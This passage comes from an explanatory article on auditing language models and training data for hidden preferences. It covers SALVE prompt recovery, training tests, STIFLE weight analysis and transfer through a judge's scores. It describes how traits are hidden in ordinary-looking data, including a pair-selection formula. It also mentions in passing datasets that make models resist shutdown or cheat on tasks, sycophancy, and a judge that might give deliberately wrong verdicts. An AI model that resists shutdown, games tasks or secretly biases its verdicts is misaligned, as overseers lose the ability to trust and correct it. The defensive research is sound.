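Naming the type of intention helped only a little with Olmo. Descriptions of a "hidden harmful intention" and a "hidden benevolent intention" separated harm from friendship with an AUC of 0.56, or 0.61 with shorter wording. With Qwen, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.88. A specific description is still safer, and comparing it with closely related ones shows whether the text matches that description in particular.

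### Turning a score into a probability

An investigator with one suspected model needs to know how strong the evidence is, which an AUC does not show. If Λ were the true log-likelihood ratio and both sources were equally likely beforehand, the probability of source A would be 1 / (1 + e^(−Λ)). A Λ of 10 would then give a probability of 99.995%.

The base model's scores do not justify such confidence. To measure the problem, Amram fitted this formula to texts with known sources:

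P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aΛ + b)))

A score that can be taken at face value has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. For single texts, *a* was between 0.9 and 1.4 when the writer did the scoring, but between 0.11 and 0.75 when the base model did. For 30 answers from the secret-harm and default models, the base model's totals had *a* = 0.19 and *b* = −2.13. A total of 10, which would be overwhelming evidence of secret harm at face value, therefore becomes 0.19 × 10 − 2.13 = −0.23, or a 44% probability of secret harm. The total has to exceed about 11 before it favours secret harm.

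The scores overstate the evidence because they are too noisy. When true log-likelihood ratios follow a bell curve, their variance within each source equals the gap between the two sources' averages. For single secret-harm answers, Amram's figures imply a gap of about 0.9 but a variance of about 4.4. Dividing the gap by the variance gives 0.2, close to the fitted *a*. The base model did not write the answers, so much of the difference between its two probabilities probably comes from wording that the hidden prompt did not affect.

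Forensic linguists face the same problem when they compare the probability of a disputed text under two hypotheses about its author. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains that uncorrected ratios may rank evidence correctly even though their size means little. The usual correction, calibration, fits *a* and *b* on texts of known authorship that resemble those in the case. Such texts can be hard to find for a threatening letter, for example.

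An investigator who can choose the suspected model's system prompt can create such texts, just as they could to check whether a judge's ranking is reversed. They then score the texts and fit *a* and *b*. Amram tested this by fitting on half of the questions and applying the correction to the rest. The results were measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes and equals 0.693 if every answer is 50%. For 30 secret-harm or default answers, the raw scores had a log-loss of 2.115, far worse than always answering 50%. Calibration reduced it to 0.349, close to the 0.298 that the best possible *a* and *b* would give.

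The correction has to come from the same model and the same two hypotheses. When Amram took it from owl and eagle number lists, the log-loss for secret harm was 0.90, again worse than always answering 50%. A correction taken from another model family also failed. The successful result is a best case, because the prompted model was exactly the one that had written the texts. The correction may fit less well if the preference came from training.

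Calibration may be possible without labelled texts. Barlow and colleagues propose two corrections that scale an authorship score using the text's length or repetitiveness. Across 15 collections of texts, the better correction beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. Amram did not try this on hidden preferences, where the errors may have other causes.

The probability that a model has a suspected preference depends on both the calibrated score and how likely the preference was beforehand. A calibrated total of 3 means the evidence is about 20 times as probable if the model has the preference as if it doesn't. If only one model in 100 has the preference, the probability that this one does is about 17%.

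### Why the probabilities can hold more than the verdict

A judge must estimate how probable a prompt is, given the text. The probability test works in the opposite direction and needs only the probability of the text, given a description. This is close to what base models are trained to do, which is to predict text from what came before it. Amram points out that an earlier method for classifying texts also worked in this direction and could outperform asking a model for the label.

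Linguists had already noticed a gap between models' answers and the probabilities they assign to text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) warned against relying on prompts to find out what a model knows about language. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They compared the sentences' probabilities, then asked the models which sentence was better. Both methods were usually right, but they agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25.

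A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. This could explain why Olmo had no general advantage in recognising its own secret prompts. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked directly. The models in Amram's test had about 7 billion parameters, so the advantage of probabilities over verdicts might shrink with larger models.

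Amram draws on *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), to explain why a base model should have useful probabilities for a secretly harmful assistant. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. If a hidden prompt moves the model towards a different character, the base model should already have learned something about how that character writes.

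Marks and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence for the theory, including internal patterns that mark helpful, professional characters in base models and the Assistant in post-trained ones. They are unsure how completely the theory explains what AI assistants do. Amram's results fit the theory's prediction, but they don't show that characters are the reason for them.

A simpler mathematical account makes much the same prediction. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, represent each system prompt *s*, and each question *p* with its response *r*, as a list of numbers, or vector. The log-probability of the response is then approximately an inner product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

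log P(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

Here φ(s) is the prompt's vector and ψ(p, r) is the vector for the question and response. Suppose adding an owl prompt changes φ by (0.3, −0.2), and a number list has the vector (2, 1). The log-probability rises by 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the prompt makes the list about 1.5 times as probable. Real vectors would have around 10,000 entries. Almost any prompt makes most texts slightly more or less probable, whatever the texts are about, and many small differences in the same direction add up.

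*Lecture 20* (Syla and Li, 2026), notes from an MIT course, also states the assumption that the response vectors are roughly the same in different models. This would explain, without appealing to characters, why Qwen's base model can detect Olmo's secret prompts. Aden-Ali and colleagues use nearly the same score as Amram for the opposite purpose. They select existing training examples that a chosen prompt makes more probable, and a model trained on these examples behaves as if it had received the prompt. For example, a model answered in Spanish after training on data that contained no Spanish.

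Hadley and Gultepe attribute much of the signal in number lists to accidental connections in one model's weights. If they are right, similar prompts would not necessarily produce similar lists, and a different model should learn little from them. Amram's number results partly support this. The model that wrote the lists could nearly always distinguish an owl-lover's list from a default one, but its own base model barely could. However, descriptions of related preferences also worked on Olmo's lists, and they worked less well the less related they were to owls, with AUCs of 0.91 for owls, 0.85 for birds and about 0.72 for dogs. Qwen's lists did not show this pattern. The cross-family results come from prose, so they do not rule out a mostly accidental signal in numbers.

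Most plausibly, a hidden prompt has some effects that many models share and others specific to one model. A base model can detect some of the shared effects, and the model that wrote the text can detect both kinds.

### What the test needs

The investigator needs the suspected model's answers and the questions that produced them, but not its weights or probabilities. They also need a base model that returns the probability of every token in a text they supply. Anyone can get this by running an open model, but not from a service that only reports probabilities for its own replies. For calibration, the investigator must also be able to give the suspected model new system prompts.

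A post-trained judge with its own hidden aim could deliberately give wrong verdicts. Amram argues that a base model used for scoring is less likely to do this because it has no fixed character or aim, but calls the idea speculative.

The test's main limit is that it compares only the descriptions it receives, and it always ranks one of them highest, even if none is right. If the library suspected its chatbot of favouring e-books or a particular publisher, the test would give no reliable evidence about a hidden preference for keeping conversations long.

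Adding more candidate preferences makes it more likely that the list includes the right one, but also creates more chances for error. With 20 wrong candidates and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the errors are independent. Amram suggests using a broad comparison to choose the leading candidates and then testing those in pairs. The second stage should use new answers, so that a candidate that led by luck doesn't benefit from the same luck again.

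In principle, a model's answers can narrow down which system prompt it was given. Hu and colleagues proved that, if the set of texts is large enough, the model that wrote them assigns them a higher probability under the real system prompt than under any other.

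## Recovering an unknown preference from a dataset

Suppose the library buys 10,000 example answers written by another company's model and plans to fine-tune its chatbot on them. The answers look ordinary. If the model that wrote them had a hidden preference, staff would not know which preference to test for, so they need a way to identify candidates.

### Reading and filtering the data

Reading a dataset sometimes gives useful clues. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) created thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, such as making it resist being shut down. On 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. But the readers had possible answers to choose from,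 which the library does not have.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026), by contrast, reports that neither people nor leading models can reliably identify such signals by reading. The signals are especially hard to detect in lists of numbers. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving model's lists from ordinary ones. Even though it learned from labelled examples, the classifier reached an AUC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

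Removing whatever looks unusual does not solve the problem either. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) found the character that a model with a hidden trait overused most at a particular position, banned it there, and generated new text. A slug-loving model wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it overused 8 as the third digit. A new excess appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts. Under the widest ban they tested, a student model still picked up the preference, but only about a quarter as strongly.

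### Why the true prompt fits best

SALVE, a method that Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, searches for a system prompt that would explain the data. It measures how badly a prompt fits by its loss:

loss(s) = average of −log P(y | x, s)

Here *x* is a question, *y* is the answer in the dataset and *s* is the system prompt. A prompt that makes the answers more probable has a lower loss.

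Suppose the real prompt makes a model write 7 as its next digit 60% of the time and 3 the other 40%. In a large dataset, the real prompt's loss is −0.6 × log 0.6 − 0.4 × log 0.4 = 0.673. A neutral prompt that gives each digit 50% has a loss of 0.693, and one that exaggerates the pattern to 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.778. In general, a prompt's expected loss is the real prompt's loss plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for the difference between their probabilities. The penalty is never negative, so no prompt can have a lower expected loss than the real one.

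Another prompt could tie with it only by giving exactly the same probabilities. Hu and colleagues extend an earlier proof to show that the chance of this is zero under mild conditions on how the model was trained.

The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled from the model's full range of tokens. But the experiments used 10,000 lists per dataset and removed badly formatted ones, and Qwen's default settings excluded improbable tokens and discouraged repetition. The proof also treats the model's weights as exact numbers, while computers round them.

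A larger problem is that the proof doesn't provide a way to find the best prompt. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁹⁰ possible 30-word prompts. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a prompt with nearly the lowest loss will be similar in meaning to the best one.

### How SALVE finds a prompt

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. SALVE puts 128 random embeddings where the system prompt would normally go, then adjusts them in small steps to make the answers in the dataset more probable, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The adjusted embeddings are called a soft prompt. They can fit the data better than words can because they don't have to match real tokens.

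A soft prompt is unreadable, and replacing each embedding with the nearest real token mostly gives nonsense. SALVE instead prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt and supplies the start of the reply, such as an opening quotation mark. The reply often describes what the soft prompt makes the model do. Researchers do not fully understand why this works. It also fails fairly often, and the model gives a stock reply such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeats the request.

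SALVE therefore builds the description one sentence at a time, using a beam search:

1. The model proposes 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, which are all empty at first.
2. SALVE uses each of the 64 results as an ordinary system prompt and measures its loss on the same 256 training examples.
3. It keeps the four with the lowest loss and repeats the process, for 12 rounds in all.

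SALVE returns the prompt with the lowest loss from any round. If the data came from a model with a preference for cats, SALVE keeps a sentence about cats because that sentence makes the number lists more probable, so it doesn't need instructions to look for animals.

### Results on number lists

Hu and colleagues made four datasets by telling Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls and then asking it to continue number sequences. They ran each method five times per dataset, and the table gives the averages. The last column shows how often the model named the target animal as its favourite when given that row's prompt.

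| Prompt | Loss | Runs that named the animal | Target named as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| Found by LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| Proposed by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

SALVE's prompts closed about three-quarters of the gap between the default prompt and the real one. LARGO, the earlier method that SALVE builds on, also trains a soft prompt and asks the model to describe it, but then uses the description to start a new soft prompt instead of running a beam search. SALVE succeeded 18 times and LARGO 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version of SALVE that chose the best of many complete descriptions also succeeded 18 times, so the beam search added little on this task.

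GBDA, which searches directly for strings of tokens, closed 60% of the gap, but its prompts were gibberish. A low loss is therefore not enough to reveal a preference. GPT-5.4-mini wrote readable prompts, such as one for a "strict numeric puzzle solver", but they fitted the data worse than the default did. It did succeed in all five runs when the hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern that is easy to see in the lists.

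These methods can also identify the wrong preference. LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data praised "the beauty and elegance of cats". Someone who did not know the answer would have no reason to doubt that result, so running the search several times and comparing the outputs is safer.

### Results on preference data

Many training datasets contain pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Hu and colleagues used the selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues to hide a trait in such data. They started with 740,000 existing pairs and kept 25,000 in which a particular system prompt most increased a small model's preference for the answer already marked as better. One prompt told the model to always agree with the user, and another told it to be evil.

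They then ran SALVE with five different models, four of them unrelated to the one that had selected the pairs. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model. A judge checked whether any guess matched the real trait. For almost all the models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts, and the guesses were almost never right. The results on random pairs suggest that SALVE rarely raises false alarms, and the other results show that it can work without the model that selected the pairs.

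The recovered prompts also contained invented details. One prompt, recovered from data that favoured agreement, described a speaker who would "only compliment you" but was "very judgmental about carbs". Someone auditing a dataset of unknown origin could not tell from the prompt alone which part to believe. A single prompt may also describe only the strongest effect in a dataset that has several.

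### Training a student and questioning it

In the training test, which is more direct, the auditor fine-tunes one copy of a model on the suspicious dataset and another on clean data in the same format, then asks both the same questions. The second copy is a control, because fine-tuning on any data can change a model's answers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on neutral data changed the probability the model assigned to some animals, so comparing the copy trained on the suspicious dataset with the original model could produce a false alarm.

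In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) had two copies of Qwen2.5-7B continue the same number sequences, one with a prompt saying it loved pandas and the other with the default prompt. They then trained two student models on 7,500 lists from the panda-prompted copy and two controls on 7,500 lists from the default copy. Over 50 questions about favourite animals, the students gave "panda" an average probability of 53% and 56%, compared with 17% for the controls. This gap of about 37 percentage points is evidence that the preference transferred to the students.

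The result depended on how the researchers stored the weights. Companies often compress models by rounding their weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4. One 4-bit method widened the gap to about 47 points, and another, with rounding errors of almost the same size, narrowed it to about 11. Compression had much less effect on students that had learned to prefer pandas from text that openly mentioned them. The auditor should therefore test the compressed version that people will use.

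The main difficulty is knowing what to ask. Masud and Shefa already knew that the preference involved animals. An auditor who didn't know the subject would have to ask about many unrelated ones, which would produce false alarms, just as testing many candidate descriptions does. The auditor would then need to train new students and check whether the same differences appeared again. Asking only about favourites is also not enough, because Dubiński and colleagues found that number lists and similar data could pass on a tendency to cheat on computer tasks.

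The answers may point to a preference close to the hidden one. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher model that prefers one colour can make a student model more likely to name a related colour.

### Why a student may learn nothing

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the original experiment with three open models and extended it to preferences for actors and politicians, and to chess moves as training data. Qwen again picked up animal preferences from number lists. In the largest effect they describe, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of replies after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, against 0.06% for the control. The effects were smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Chess moves passed on preferences less strongly than numbers did.

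Some effects were reversed. Qwen students trained on numbers from models with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did, so an auditor should look for decreases as well as increases. In about half their replies, Qwen students trained on numbers from models with animal preferences also stopped giving a simple answer, so it is worth reading the replies as well as counting how often they name each animal.

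Other studies show how much depends on the trait and the training method:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested 16 animals. Qwen did not pick up a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. It did not pick up peacocks after two passes through the data either, but it did after ten.
- Nief and colleagues found a weak effect for eagles with a small LoRA add-on, a strong one with a larger add-on, and none for dolphins at any size.
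- In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano learned from paraphrased text instead of numbers. Two of five preferences passed on strongly, two weakly and one not detectably.

A student that does not change is weak evidence that the data is clean. Hu and colleagues' Llama students changed very little at first, but they started to pick up the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during both training and testing. They also picked it up when the researchers trained only the model's embedding table.

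An auditor can make a negative result more informative by planting known preferences in similar data and checking how often the same training reveals them. Suppose one in ten datasets has a hidden preference and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the test finds 60% of planted preferences, a negative result lowers the chance that a dataset has a hidden preference from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 95%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that real preferences are as easy to detect as planted ones.

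### Looking for the preference in the weights

The auditor can avoid choosing questions by examining how training changed the student's weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes STIFLE, which needs several datasets written by the same teacher for different tasks. A separate copy of one model is fine-tuned on each dataset, and the change in its weights is recorded. If the teacher's preference affects everything it writes, it should change the weights in a similar way each time, while the skills needed for each task should vary.

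Here is an invented example with four datasets. The numbers show how far each dataset moves the weights in two directions.

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, by four to one. Dividing each mean by its variance gives an estimate that points almost entirely towards the preference. In practice, nobody knows the two directions in advance, so STIFLE does the same calculation for all directions at once:

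estimate ∝ S⁻¹ × average weight change

The matrix S records how changes in the weights vary and which changes vary together. Egan and colleagues proved that the estimate is close to the preference if the preference is much more consistent across datasets than any shared skill and its strength does not vary with those skills.

They tested STIFLE on animal preferences with Qwen2.5-7B and ten tasks, including number lists, code, maths and news summaries. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the student's weight change. When they removed the right amount, the preference disappeared and the student did its task about as well as before. To find out what the direction meant, they made a much larger change along it. The model then began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An even larger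 change made its output incoherent.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher had no hidden preference, so the auditor has to interpret it. If a large change along that direction reveals no preference, the students acquired none that meets the method's assumptions. Egan and colleagues argue that a preference that varies a lot between datasets is less dangerous, because students will not acquire it reliably. This argument is reasonable for a favourite animal but less convincing for a behaviour meant to appear only in rare circumstances. They did not test such behaviours, and they used only one model and one size of LoRA add-on.

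*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a "weight lens" that detects hidden traits in a student model from its LoRA update, without the training data. The lens separated students with a hidden trait from neutral ones with an AUC of 0.998, and it identified the traits better than the students' answers did.

Evidence in the weights does not show how strongly a model will express the preference. In Masud and Shefa's experiment, both compression methods kept over 99% of the weight change from training, even though one made the panda preference stronger and the other made it much weaker.

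### How the location of the signal limits an audit

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) argues that no single audit works for every trait, because different traits reach the student model through different parts of the model. The student models learned from the teacher model's outputs with selected parts left out, and the study compares three cases.

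The first is a small network that reads handwritten digits. The teacher has extra outputs that play no part in its training. A student learns only to copy those outputs on random noise, yet it then recognises digits much better than chance. This works if teacher and student start with the same weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains this using a simplified case with one training step, in which copying the extra outputs cannot push the student's digit answers away from the direction that improved the teacher's.

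In this case, an auditor can predict the transfer before training the student. Madl's test compares the direction of the student's first weight update with the direction the teacher's weights moved during the teacher's training. The closer the two directions were, the more the student learned, with a correlation of about 0.95. The test needs the teacher's weights from before and after training, which the seller of a dataset might not provide.

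The second case is a language model's preference for a particular name. Madl removed the name from what the student learned to predict, but the student's average probability for it still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40. The preference passed through tokens similar to the name in the model's output layer. Comparing weight directions before training does not reliably detect the preference, because the transfer does not depend on a shared starting point. Scanning the trained student for unusually probable tokens can reveal it.

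The third case is sycophancy, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Madl excluded from training the words that express agreement or correction, and students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Four audits failed to detect the sycophancy in two families of models. No single token becomes suspiciously probable, because the behaviour depends on what the user has said. SALVE did find sycophancy in preference data, but the hidden instruction in that data was to agree in every case.

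An audit that works for one kind of trait can therefore give false reassurance about another. For example, a scan that finds no suspicious names is not evidence that the model will correct a user's mistakes.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the auditor needs | Work involved | Likely causes of false alarms | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | The dataset | A judge or a person reads samples | Ordinary patterns that look suspicious | Very little, if the trace is statistical |
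| SALVE | The dataset and the weights of a suitable model | About 1.5 hours per run on one A100 graphics chip for the animal data | Invented details or a wrong but plausible preference | The search found no single prompt that explains the data and reveals a preference |
| Training test | The dataset, matching clean data and a model to train | At least one student and one control, preferably several of each | Changes that any training would cause, or asking many questions | These students did not show the preference on these questions |
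| STIFLE | Several datasets by the same teacher and a model to train | One student per dataset, then tests of the direction | A shared skill or habit that looks like a preference | Training did not pass on a preference consistently across the datasets |

With only one purchased dataset, the library could start with SALVE. Staff would run it several times on the purchased answers and on clean answers to similar questions. If SALVE repeatedly produced prompts about a particular publisher from the purchased data but not from the clean data, that publisher would be a candidate. Staff could then compare it with other publishers, using the probability test on answers they had not given to SALVE.

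A training test would show whether the preference affects the library's own chatbot. Staff should use the same model, training settings and compression that they plan to use for the public version, then ask it for book recommendations and question it directly about publishers. If SALVE finds a preference but the student does not change, staff should still be cautious about reusing the data, because a different model, or the same model trained differently, might learn the preference.

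Even if neither method finds anything, the data could still teach a behaviour that depends on circumstances. For such behaviours, Madl advises controlling where the teacher and its data come from rather than relying on checks of the finished model. The library could ask the seller which model wrote the answers and what system prompt it had.

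## Testing whether a judge's scores pass its own preference to a model

Asking a chatbot's seller where its training data came from does not help if the chatbot picks up a preference later from a judge's scores. Suppose a library's chatbot trains only on its own answers, which a judge scores. The chatbot never sees the judge's text, so staff have no suspicious text to read or filter. But the scores determine which answers become more probable, and that can be enough to pass on the judge's preference. This differs from preference leakage, in which a judge favours a student model that learned from the judge's text.

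### How a ranking can change a preference

In reinforcement learning from a judge's scores, a model makes several attempts at the same request and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so only the relative scores within a group affect training.

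A model uses the same weights to produce number lists and to answer questions about animals, so making one list more probable can also make "cat" a slightly more probable answer, even if a reader could find nothing in the list to explain it. In this invented example, one judge prefers cats and the other prefers dogs. The last column shows how far the student would move towards cats if training made that list more probable.

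| List | Cat judge's score | Dog judge's score | Relative score, cat judge | Relative score, dog judge | Push towards cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | +1 | +1 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 3 | +1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, give an approximate formula for one training step:

change in preference ≈ η × (A₁k₁ + A₂k₂ + …)

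Here *A* is a list's relative score, *k* is its push and η is the learning rate. Leaving out η, the cat judge moves its student by 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the dog judge moves its own by 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.5. Lists A and D affect both students equally, so the gap of 0.8 comes entirely from B and C, where the judges disagree.

### Training on a biased judge's labels

Magistrali and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with preference labels, which mark one answer in a pair as better. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student had no special prompt and wrote up to five continuations of each number sequence. The judge had a prompt describing a preference, such as loving cats and thinking about them all the time.

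The researchers scored each list by how much more probable it was under the cat prompt than under a neutral prompt, instead of asking this judge for a verdict. They marked the list with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Suppose one list has a log-probability of −30.0 under the cat prompt and −30.4 under the neutral one, while another has −28.0 and −27.7. Their scores are +0.4 and −0.3, so the first list ranks higher, even though the second is more probable under both prompts.

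The researchers trained one student on these labels, another on the same labels swapped, and a control student on pairs that a neutral judge had chosen. They mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They then asked each student 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal and measured the probability of each option.

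| Animal | Normal labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

The paper does not give a unit, but the figures appear to be percentage points. For cats and lions, the two students moved in opposite directions, as expected if the labels carried the preference. The effect for pandas was small. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred lists alone had total effects of only 1.22 for cats, 2.26 for lions and 1.35 for pandas.

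When one student is compared with a control, labels had a larger effect than a biased teacher's text for lions (9.51 against 1.40) but a slightly smaller one for cats (5.47 against 6.52). Magistrali and colleagues report a larger effect from labels for both animals, but their figure for labels adds the movements of two students, while their figure for text uses only one.

The paper also describes the labels as carrying one bit per comparison. One bit is enough to record which of two lists is better, but this judge also chose which two of the five lists formed the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five lists, so each comparison can carry up to about 4.3 bits.

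In a second round, the students wrote new lists, the judge labelled them and the students trained again. With ordinary fine-tuning, the total effects rose to 1.92 for cats, 3.72 for lions and 1.92 for pandas. With DPO, they fell to 8.24, 9.58 and 0.18. The effects grew only with ordinary fine-tuning, the method with the weaker effect, although the paper's summary says that traits strengthen over repeated rounds.

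### When the judge has to choose

Subtracting a neutral judge's score makes a hidden preference much easier to pass on, because it removes what all the judges have in common, such as a tendency to favour typical lists. In Kim and Choi's experiments, this shared part made up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect. An ordinary verdict does not include this subtraction.

Magistrali and colleagues therefore tried a more ordinary judge as well. They gave it two lists, labelled M and I, and asked it to choose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the letter probabilities across the two orders to find the winner. They then trained student models with DPO on the normal and swapped labels.

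The table shows how often the student trained on normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels did. If the labels had no effect, the average over many training runs should be 50%.

| How the judge chose | Source of its preference | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability differences | Prompt | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| M or I | Prompt | 0% | 12% | 34% |
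| M or I | Training | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| M or I | Training and prompt | 2% | 84% | 62% |

When only a prompt biased the judge, the results for written choices ran opposite to the judge's preference for all three animals. The result for cats was 0%, a complete reversal, because the student trained on swapped labels favoured cats more on every question. Either the choices passed on the opposite of the judge's preference or the two students came to differ by chance. The paper instead interprets the results as robustness against hidden preferences.

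Chance could plausibly explain this result, because the paper does not report repeating the training with different random seeds. Its margins of error reflect only the number of questions, and 50 rewordings put to the same student are not independent tests. The stronger results have the same weakness.

The training seems to have increased the preference for cats whichever way the labels pointed. The student trained on normal labels favoured cats more than the control student did on 82% of questions, and the student trained on swapped labels did so on 100%. Without the swapped-label student, the 82% result would have misleadingly looked like successful transfer.

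Judges with a trained-in preference did better for lions and pandas, so written choices may sometimes pass on a preference. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for probability differences, and the main results do not establish that everyday verdicts pass on a preference.

### Choosing which labelled pairs to keep

A model can also influence a student by selecting pairs that someone else has already labelled, as in the preference data on which Hu and colleagues tested SALVE. The selection method, from Aden-Ali and colleagues, keeps the pairs with the highest scores on this formula:

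score = [log P(r⁺ | s) − log P(r⁻ | s)] − [log P(r⁺) − log P(r⁻)]

Here r⁺ is the answer already marked as better, r⁻ is the other answer, and *s* is a system prompt such as "You really love owls." All four probabilities also depend on the user's question, which the formula omits for brevity. If the better answer leads by 3.0 with the owl prompt and by 2.5 without it, the score is 0.5.

Hu and colleagues confirmed that DPO on pairs selected this way strengthened the target trait, compared with both the original model and a model trained on random pairs. Human-written labels therefore don't guarantee that preference data is safe if a company uses a model to filter it.

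DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, controlled by a setting called β. Feng and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can strengthen a hidden preference. They trained a small OLMo model on 15,000 pairs selected with an owl prompt. At a β of 0.02, the students barely acquired the preference. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it, both in students trained with small add-ons and in those trained in full. This shows that a stronger penalty is not a reliable safeguard. They suggest that the penalty favours simple changes, and that liking owls is a simple change that fits many of the pairs at once, but they have not yet tested this explanation directly.

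### Reinforcement learning with paired judges

Kim and Choi's study, from October 2026, is closer to how developers now train models, because the judge keeps scoring new attempts as the student changes. The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had acquired a favourite animal from a prompt or fine-tuning. The students wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 3.47, and the rules penalised any list that contained the animals' names.

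The score was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list, with no neutral score subtracted. The judge still did not write out a score. At each of 80 training steps, the student made eight attempts at each of 32 requests.

Every run had a partner with the same starting weights and requests but a judge that preferred a different animal. The researchers measured each student's preference as the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, averaged over 40 questions. Transfer was half the difference between the two students' changes:

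S = ½ × (change with judge 1 − change with judge 2)

In one condition, Llama wrote numbers, and one judge preferred sloths and the other lemurs. Over the first eight pairs of runs, the students' preference for sloths over lemurs fell by an average of 0.595 with the sloth judge and 0.772 with the lemur judge. It fell less with the sloth judge, so S is +0.089. Comparing the sloth judge's students only with their starting point would have suggested that the judge had weakened their preference for sloths.

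The experiment had 48 conditions, which combined two students, two ways of giving the judge a preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi dropped two conditions because only 29% of the student's first lists followed the rules, leaving 46 with 8 to 28 pairs of runs each. Transfer was clear in 17 of the 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in 20 such findings should be false. All 17 effects were toward the judge's preference, and six came from numbers alone.

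An eighteenth condition just missed the 5% threshold. The conditions share students and questions, so their results are not fully independent. A stricter correction that allows for this lowers the number of conditions that pass at a 10% false-discovery rate from 18 to 10. The experiment did not detect transfer in the remaining conditions, but it may still have occurred.

In one of the 17 conditions, the lists had readable clues. Qwen's early lists of invented words included real ones such as "squishy" and "gooey", and the slug judge preferred lists with such words. Excluding this condition did not change the other results.

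### Four stages from the judge to the answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages:

1. The judge's preference has to affect its scores.
2. The lists that it favours have to be ones that push this particular student towards the preference.
3. The push has to add up over training.
4. The change has to reach the student's answers.

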